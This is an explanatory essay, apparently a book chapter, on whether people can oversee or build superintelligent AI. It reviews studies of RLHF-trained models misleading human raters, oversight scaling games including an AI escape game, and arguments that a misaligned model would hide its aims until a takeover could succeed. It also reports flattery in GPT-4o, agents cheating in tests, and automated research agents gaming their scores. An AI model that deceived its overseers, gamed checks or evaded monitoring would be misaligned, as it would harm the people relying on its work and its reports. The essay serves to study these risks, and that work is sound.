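A persuasive adviser is a greater problem if training rewards persuasion. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually build a second model to imitate the raters, then adjust the first to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its tasks or only better at appearing correct.

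The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Unlike Khan's judges, they could read the passage. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks, so they could check whether the work people approved was correct.

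After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. People accepted far more of the wrong work:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

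In the first of these settings, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its faulty programs were harder to read.

Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's work improved and its mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that the model had misled people because it was rewarded for approval rather than correctness. The result also supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern that training on approval leaves errors where reviewers are least likely to see them.

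Careful experts without the time limits might do better, and the models were small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues did not test how the effect changes when reviewers are more skilled. But companies also collect many ratings from people in a hurry, and a more capable model would make errors that are harder for reviewers to find.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Another approach is to accept that the judge will make mistakes and hope that the stronger system does not copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human judge. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included.

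Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on weak labels then recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, or half the gap. A strong model that only copied the weak model would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

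On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. It typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks and mainly needed the labels to identify which one to do. Burns and colleagues then rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the share recovered to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task.

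On chess puzzles, results were worse when the student model was much larger than its teacher. Using models of intermediate size helped, with each one labelling examples for the next. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. This task is the closest to what developers do when they train a model to behave as people want.

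A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to overfitting to its labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen this overfitting in their experiments. When the strong model was much more capable than the weak one, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the weak model's errors. They could identify the best point to stop training only because they had the correct answers. Researchers have since used AI agents to try to improve this kind of training.

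The experiment is probably easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which included examples of people doing these tasks well, but no such examples would exist for work beyond any person's ability. A superintelligence would also have extensive knowledge of how people think, so it might predict its human teachers' answers, including their errors, more easily than GPT-4 could predict the errors of a small language model.

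### How oversight fails as the gap grows

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. In the first, a debate, the overseer was the judge. In the second, villagers had to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the third, the overseer looked for a fault planted in a program. In the fourth, an AI playing a monitor tried to stop another AI from escaping from a fictional company.

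They gave each model an Elo rating for each side of a game and compared both with its general rating, which came from public votes on chatbot answers. General ability may not help a model equally on both sides. In the debates, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. In the tests with planted faults, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked.

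Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Three steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 73% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general rating, and the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

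| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Planted fault | 10.0% |
| Escape | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates for the other games fall further as the gap widens.

These percentages were calculated from lines fitted to single games. Nobody ran the chains, and the method assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. In the escape game, an AI narrator also decided how the story went, so the score is weak evidence of whether a real system could escape. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The more useful result is that the design of an oversight task affects which side gains from greater intelligence, so developers have some control over this.

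Even if each new generation of AI is fairly safe, the risk accumulates. If every generation carried an independent 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after seven generations would be about 48% (0.9^7). In a fast run of recursive self-improvement, seven generations might not take long.

### Combining human and AI raters

A person who is worse than an AI system overall may still catch some of its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind's Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried to use this in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from an AI system's answers to users and checked human and AI verdicts against careful labels. The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and majority votes among them reached 80.6%.

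The checker was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3%. The gain was small because people were better on only about a seventh of the sentences.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear overall benefit. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and they did no worse where it was wrong. In a follow-up with more raters, showing only this evidence brought the combined score to 91.3%, with nearly 30% fewer errors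 than the AI made alone.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, unaided people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing verdicts and confidence now made them worse. Dividing the work between people and AI still beat either alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same effect in work closer to safety, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They chose tasks on which AI did fairly badly and collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Panels of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and an AI model from Anthropic's Sonnet series was right on 65.3%.

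People and the model made only some of the same mistakes. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. People also added more than a second AI model did, because the two models' errors were more alike. This fits the earlier point about agreement among experts who learned from the same sources.

AI help removed much of this advantage. In one setup, people saw up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy where the model was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Improvement where the model was right added about 4.8 points to their overall score, while the decline where it was wrong subtracted about 5.6. A second setup, which split each task into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also made people much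 less likely to correct the model.

Help that raises people's average accuracy can still weaken oversight, because a person who corrects a wrong model may prevent harm, while one who agrees with a correct model adds little. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy was 89.7% unaided, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. The researchers had not fully controlled the composition of the groups they compared, so some of the difference may have another cause.

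Automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human assistance. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using only the human answers or only the AI answers, whichever was better. Jain and colleagues had succeeded on one familiar task with a checker whose confidence tracked its accuracy, but across many kinds of safety work, the available confidence scores did not identify the model's mistakes well enough.

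### Misjudging how much AI helps

People can also be wrong about the effect AI has on their own work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

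A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. They had done this kind of work for years, and they misjudged something a clock could measure.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Returning developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some held back tasks they did not want to do without it. In February 2026, METR concluded that the trial probably understated the benefit of AI, and changed its design.

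The slowdown of early 2025 therefore doesn't show what AI tools can do now. But the developers in the first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80), which is a reason to treat staff surveys cautiously, including the one in which Anthropic's engineers estimated their gain at about four times. If they made the same error, their real gain would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether their error was that large or in the same direction.

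### Limits of the designs

The experiments tested judges only on questions with known answers, because researchers could not have scored the results otherwise. Whether a superintelligence has acceptable aims is a fuzzy question with no known answer, so a method that works on reading comprehension may or may not work on it.

The gaps between the weaker and stronger parties were also modest. Khan's judges could have caught up with the debaters by reading a short story, and Carro's could have looked up the history of supersonic flight. Burns and colleagues used models whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million, but even their strongest model did tasks that people can do. Kenton and colleagues say the main uncertainty is whether people can follow a superhuman system's arguments well enough to judge them.

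Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If reviewers miss a small model's errors after ten minutes of testing, they will probably miss more of a better model's errors in the same time. But catching the small model's errors would not show that they can judge a much more capable model.

In these experiments, the stronger system was seldom trying to mislead anyone for its own purposes. Debaters defended wrong answers because researchers told them to, and they had been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some of Shi and colleagues' items involved deception, and people corrected a relatively large share of the AI's mistakes on them, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers knew which items were deceptive, and the makers of a superintelligence would not know which of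 its answers were.

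## Whether engineers are qualified to build superintelligence

People who cannot check a machine's answers might still have reason to trust its builders' methods. Airline passengers, for example, cannot assess the strength of a wing, so they rely on the engineers who designed and tested it.

Those engineers are fit for dangerous work partly because of their training, but mostly because their field has a theory that predicts how the aircraft will behave and ways to test it in the conditions it will fly in. They also add a safety margin to cover whatever the theory and tests have missed, and they learn from failures that the industry can survive. Few projects have had all four in full, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Medieval cathedral builders had no theory of structures, but when a vault fell, later builders could make theirs differently.

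### AI development by the same standards

A bridge engineer can calculate how far a beam will bend before anyone makes it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors in guessing text will shrink as developers add data and computing power. These laws have been fairly predictable, as Collier notes in the 2025 review *More Was Possible*. But developers can't use them to predict much about a model's conduct. They have no formula for whether a model will lie to its users, so they find out after training it.

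AI developers have an advantage over most engineers in testing because they can copy a model exactly and put it through a million trials without wearing it out. But it is hard to make the trials resemble real use, because customers set tasks that no tester thought of and models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Safety margins are even harder to calculate for AI. If a full lift weighs two tonnes and its cable can hold twenty, the cable is ten times as strong as necessary. That calculation needs both numbers in the same units. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare AI's capabilities with people's capacity to control them, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. A company can add safeguards to a model without knowing whether they are twice or half as strong as necessary. A very capable machine might also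 look for weak points in its safeguards.

The field's record is strongest in handling failures. Chatbots have invented facts and encouraged delusions, and some users have come to harm, but society has survived these faults and developers have corrected many of them. The best-known argument against building superintelligence is that society could not survive its failures and correct them afterwards.

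### The first-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even the opponents quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* consider the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Its argument about engineers has three premises:

1. A superintelligence must already be safe before anyone can test it in a position where it could overpower its makers.
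2. Success with weaker systems may not carry over to that position.
3. A field without a mature theory fails when it attempts something unprecedented.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers with anything like today's knowledge would fail. They also think the machine would then kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that it would kill everyone, because rival AI systems, close monitoring or tighter security at biological laboratories might stop a hostile machine. If so, engineers would get another attempt, though perhaps after a terrible disaster.

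### Testing a machine that could take over

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a Before and an After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

Their online material, reproduced in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the problem using the example of Bob, a co-worker whose colleagues are thinking of making him dictator of their country. They could try him out as mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good conduct there would show little about what he would do with an army. Engineers could study an AI's internal workings, or simulate an opportunity for it to seize power, but they would then be relying on an untested theory of how its thinking would change once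 the opportunity was real.

An alignment researcher in that discussion extends the story to many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, who work as interns, then as managers, then as the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province. For the final disaster to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Collier and Kraus argue more generally that if capability rises continuously, there is no clean break between machines safe to study and machines too dangerous to study, and people get more than one try.

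Defenders of the argument answer that an AI's capability can grow smoothly and still pass the point at which a takeover would succeed. No earlier test gives the AI the same choice, because a takeover would still fail.

Gradual progress therefore helps only if a machine with bad aims would reveal them early. Suppose ten successive models share a bad aim, and each has a 50% chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten hide it is less than one in a thousand. But if every model has the same reason to wait until it can win, all ten will probably hide it, and their good behavior is weak evidence that the eleventh is safe. A model might still act early if it expected its developers to replace it, since a 10% chance of success could be the best it would ever get. Much of the disagreement is about how patient a misaligned machine would be, and whether it would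 be willing to let a later model act in its place. The alignment researcher thinks such patience is unlikely, and no experiment has settled the question.

Engineers also need time to test their designs as machines become more intelligent. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, written in 2016, describes a slow scenario in which machines take fifty years to go from matching an average person to matching Einstein, and a faster one in which they take one year. Engineers could test and retest their designs throughout the slow scenario.

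### Whether lessons carry over

A change of conditions does not always matter. One participant in the same discussion remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step, because each system could align a successor only slightly more capable. These smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to work, as in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied.

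The alignment researcher also expects failures to grow in size before any catastrophe, so that even in the worst case engineers would have had many chances to learn and missed them all. One difficulty is that engineers repair the faults they can see. Suppose 30% of newly trained models have a hidden bad aim, and a monitoring tool catches 90% of those and raises no false alarms. It flags 27% of models, and a model that passes has about a 4% chance of being bad. Suppose the developers then adjust their training to reduce alarms, but this only makes bad aims harder to spot, so the tool catches just half of them. It now flags 15% of models, which looks like progress, but a model that passes has about an 18% chance of being bad.

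The numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues' experiment found a similar effect, in which training on approval raised approval without raising correctness. Real training might also remove bad aims, in which case fewer alarms would be good news, so developers need evidence other than the alarms to tell which has happened. Another participant proposes that before companies build more capable models, their present ones should almost never fail safety tests that are within their abilities.

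### Working without a mature theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who had grand principles for turning lead into gold but did not know what they were doing. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but only when they have robust tools and a theory that makes strong predictions.

Even a mature theory may not be enough to prevent engineering failures. Orbital mechanics is among the most tested theories, yet NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. According to Hackaday's *Engineering for the Long Haul, the NASA Way* (2019), two navigators had warned that the spacecraft was in the wrong position, but NASA ignored them because they had not followed the reporting procedure.

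Developers have already fixed serious faults without a theory. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier points out that by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on far more capable and independent ones.

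The book also contains a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training and goes on to take over the world. The story was not a forecast, and skill at mathematics is different from the ability to defeat humanity. Still, Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, with Claude remaining under its makers' control and no takeover following.

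The philosopher Nicholas Agar separates unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, he puts unfriendly superintelligence in the first group and concludes that fear of it should not delay AI's benefits. He may be right that people will eventually solve the problem, but that won't help much if a company builds a superintelligence before they do.

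*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mixed review, observes that Yudkowsky and Soares only sometimes limit their thesis to techniques like today's. The limited thesis is much easier to defend, and it allows that later engineers might be qualified. Even then, the premises support less confidence than Yudkowsky has shown. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Results from weaker systems may or may not carry over to stronger ones, and nobody knows the odds. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It expresses more hope that a machine with strange drives would turn down opportunities to seize power, but alarm that anyone might have to rely on that.

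### Building as soon as barely able

Bostrom doubts the builders on evolutionary grounds. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom (2014) described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution raises intelligence very slowly, while a species that can start a civilisation does so comparatively quickly, so it will probably start one when it is only just able to. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Technology advances over decades, too quickly for brains to improve, so the first species able to build a machine more intelligent than itself will probably do it with little ability to spare.

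The argument assumes that intelligence much greater than ours is possible. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit, because people differ widely from one another and machines already exceed them at particular tasks. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) suggests that any species with general intelligence may soon create dangers it can't control, since no other species in 3.7 billion years has posed a comparable risk to itself, but this generalises from a single species that has so far survived.

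*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that humans may not be intelligent enough to design a machine more intelligent than themselves. A decade of progress has made this less likely but has not ruled it out.

A larger weakness of Bostrom's argument is that building a machine and building it safely take different abilities. Humans might be barely able to build a superintelligence but well able to make it safe, or the reverse, and the argument doesn't show which. It is also about brains, while much of an engineer's ability comes from accumulated knowledge. The designers of the first jet airliners had no better brains than the Wright brothers, but they knew far more about flight. A species barely able to build something can wait until it knows more, if its companies are willing, and some people would use the time to enhance human intelligence.

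Most technologies probably began with people who were barely able to build them. Early aircraft killed many pilots, but later ones were very safe. Bostrom's argument gives a good reason to expect that the first superintelligence will be badly made. That would be worse than the early history of flight only if the first machine left no chance of building a second, which Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to prove.

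### How engineers' predictions turned out

The closest precedent for a first attempt that had to succeed comes from the Second World War. The physicist Edward Teller worried an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start runaway fusion and burn up the planet. He took his concern to Hans Bethe, head of the bomb project's theoretical division, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts.

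In 1946, three physicists wrote up the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, in a report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the fire goes out. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6, and a further cooling effect added to the margin. Governments have since exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it.

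The physicists were less careful about how much risk to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes an interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have halted the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

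Nuclear scientists did worse in March 1954, in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the general theory but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The bomb was at least 1.9 times as powerful as predicted. An error that large in the ignition calculation would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 that the physicists had found using deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

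Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, and NASA managers at around 1 in 100,000. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% by the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

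The Challenger accident began in a rubber seal. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some seals by a third of their radius, and officials had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode. The damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand the seals, so they had no grounds for calling the remaining rubber a safety margin. An AI company makes the same mistake if it concludes that its safeguards have a safety margin because its model's deceptions have been minor.

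The evening before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with warnings about AI. Like those who warn about AI, Boisjoly's group had no large statistical trials to rely on, so a lack of statistics is a poor reason to dismiss a warning. The probabilities that people give for an AI disaster are also far from tiny, so AI warnings are not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by citing a tiny chance of an immense harm.

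The Apollo programme is the best evidence in the engineers' favour. They landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, in July 1969, and six of the seven crews they sent to land there succeeded. Experts had been too pessimistic. According to Bell and Esch's *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (1989), an early study put the chance of landing someone and bringing them home at under 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped further studies of the kind.

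Apollo's engineers could predict a spacecraft's path from well-tested laws, and the programme tested almost every part of the mission in flight before attempting a landing. Apollo 10's crew took the lander to within about 16 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft and the programme continued.

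We can't estimate a failure rate from famous cases like these. But the engineers did best where a good theory covered what could go wrong, as with the risk of igniting the atmosphere and the path to the Moon. They misjudged Castle Bravo because their model left out a reaction, and *Challenger* because they didn't understand how one part behaved. AI developers also lack a good theory of a model's aims, however good they are at building data centres and running the training.

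### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg drew a general lesson from such mistakes. When experts calculate a risk, they give the probability of disaster on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full risk also includes the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

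Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is (0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001), or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. It would help much more to have other people repeat the work, or to find a separate argument that would hold even if the original failed.

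The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which critics feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

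The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the safety case. The case relied on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The estimated risk was still tiny after the correction, so the flaw did no harm.

Experts can also misinterpret a sound number. Kent notes that the analysis limited the risk to two in 100 million over ten years, and that its physicists took this to mean the collider could safely run for 500 million years, even though the permitted risk over that period would add up to roughly 100%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a later European collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When the figure is that small, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that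 the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Critics have complained that this would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can also lower a risk estimate. If there is a one in five chance that the argument behind Yudkowsky's 99.5% is flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 84%.

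The chance that an AI safety argument is flawed is probably well above 1 in 1,000. METR, for example, found the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate. If a safety assessment has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 5%, then the overall risk is at least 0.5%, however small a number the company calculates.

### Recent surprises in AI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influences that had limited flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery. The update did well on the standard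 tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

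Gray Swan, a security company, then published results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). The company had tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on their tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
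| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An optimist can read this record as evidence that testing works. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and its next model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The wide range of scores also suggests that capable models don't have to cheat. The scores of two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so something in how developers build them makes a large difference.

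The same events also show that the makers keep being surprised by their models. OpenAI did not intend the faults it found in either model, and discovered them only after training. The flattery should have been easier to foresee, because researchers already knew that training on approval can reward the wrong thing. Even at the best score, 0.8%, an agent run a million times a day would cheat 8,000 times daily. That number could be lower if ordinary work offers less temptation than Gray Swan's scenarios, but it could also be higher, because the testers could count only the cheating they noticed.

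Both readings are correct, but for a chatbot the optimistic one matters more, because a company can withdraw a bad model and try again. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o partly because the model did nothing to prevent it. A developer who hopes to get a superintelligence right at the first attempt needs to know how it will behave before switching it on. To start showing that they can predict a model's behavior, companies could publish a forecast of how often it will cheat or deceive before they begin training, and then compare the forecast with the test results.

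## Relying on AI researchers or enhanced humans instead

Someone who doubts that people can judge or build a superintelligence might still think that better researchers could. One proposal is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of making their successors safe. Another is to make some people more intelligent first and have them do that work.

### A chain of AI researchers

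In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out how to align superintelligent AI within four years. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike has since moved to Anthropic and still defends the idea.

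Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan as a chain. It starts with an AI agent, Agent 0, that is not scheming, meaning it is not pursuing a hidden aim. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to make the slightly more capable Agent 1 safe and to estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work on Agent 2, and so on, with people doing less of the research each time. As long as the steps are small, each agent may be able to do the research its successor requires, even if no person could assess the last agent.

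In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks this is much easier because the model would work in their own field and they could read and understand what it did. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of equal ability should be able to as well. Leike also thinks such a model is close. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts.

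Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that building a safe AI researcher of top human ability is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and that people might be able to build only the researcher on their own and then need its help to build the superintelligence. His other main reason is that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI greatly accelerates the work on capabilities while people still do the safety work, they will probably run out of time.

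The comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that either goal is achievable or that human-level research would be enough. Carlsmith accepts both points. He also notes that people who assess a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right, but they may not have that evidence when they check an AI's work.

Carlsmith would first automate the alignment research that is easiest to check. Some alignment work has a numerical score, and much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Other work, such as devising an overall safety strategy, resembles philosophy, where people mostly have to think and argue, and often never agree. He would then use the automated experimental research to test ways of checking the philosophical kind.

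### What AI researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic tried the first step on a problem with a numerical score: how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. OpenAI had studied this problem in 2023, and the score was again the share of the performance gap recovered. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of them recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

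The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would work only 112 hours, so some of the agents' advantage may have come from having more time.

Their methods did not always work on other tasks or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, while the second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that their simple set-up was at fault, and they had tested only one method.

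The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit all the answers and use the score to tell whether the new answer was correct. On the programming task, the strong model was supposed to learn to judge whether code was correct, but agents ran the code instead. The researchers blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but it had chosen a problem with one objective measure of success, and it says most alignment problems are less clear-cut.

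In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults, including flattery, deception and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents could see their scores on several public tests, but the researchers kept another test hidden and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

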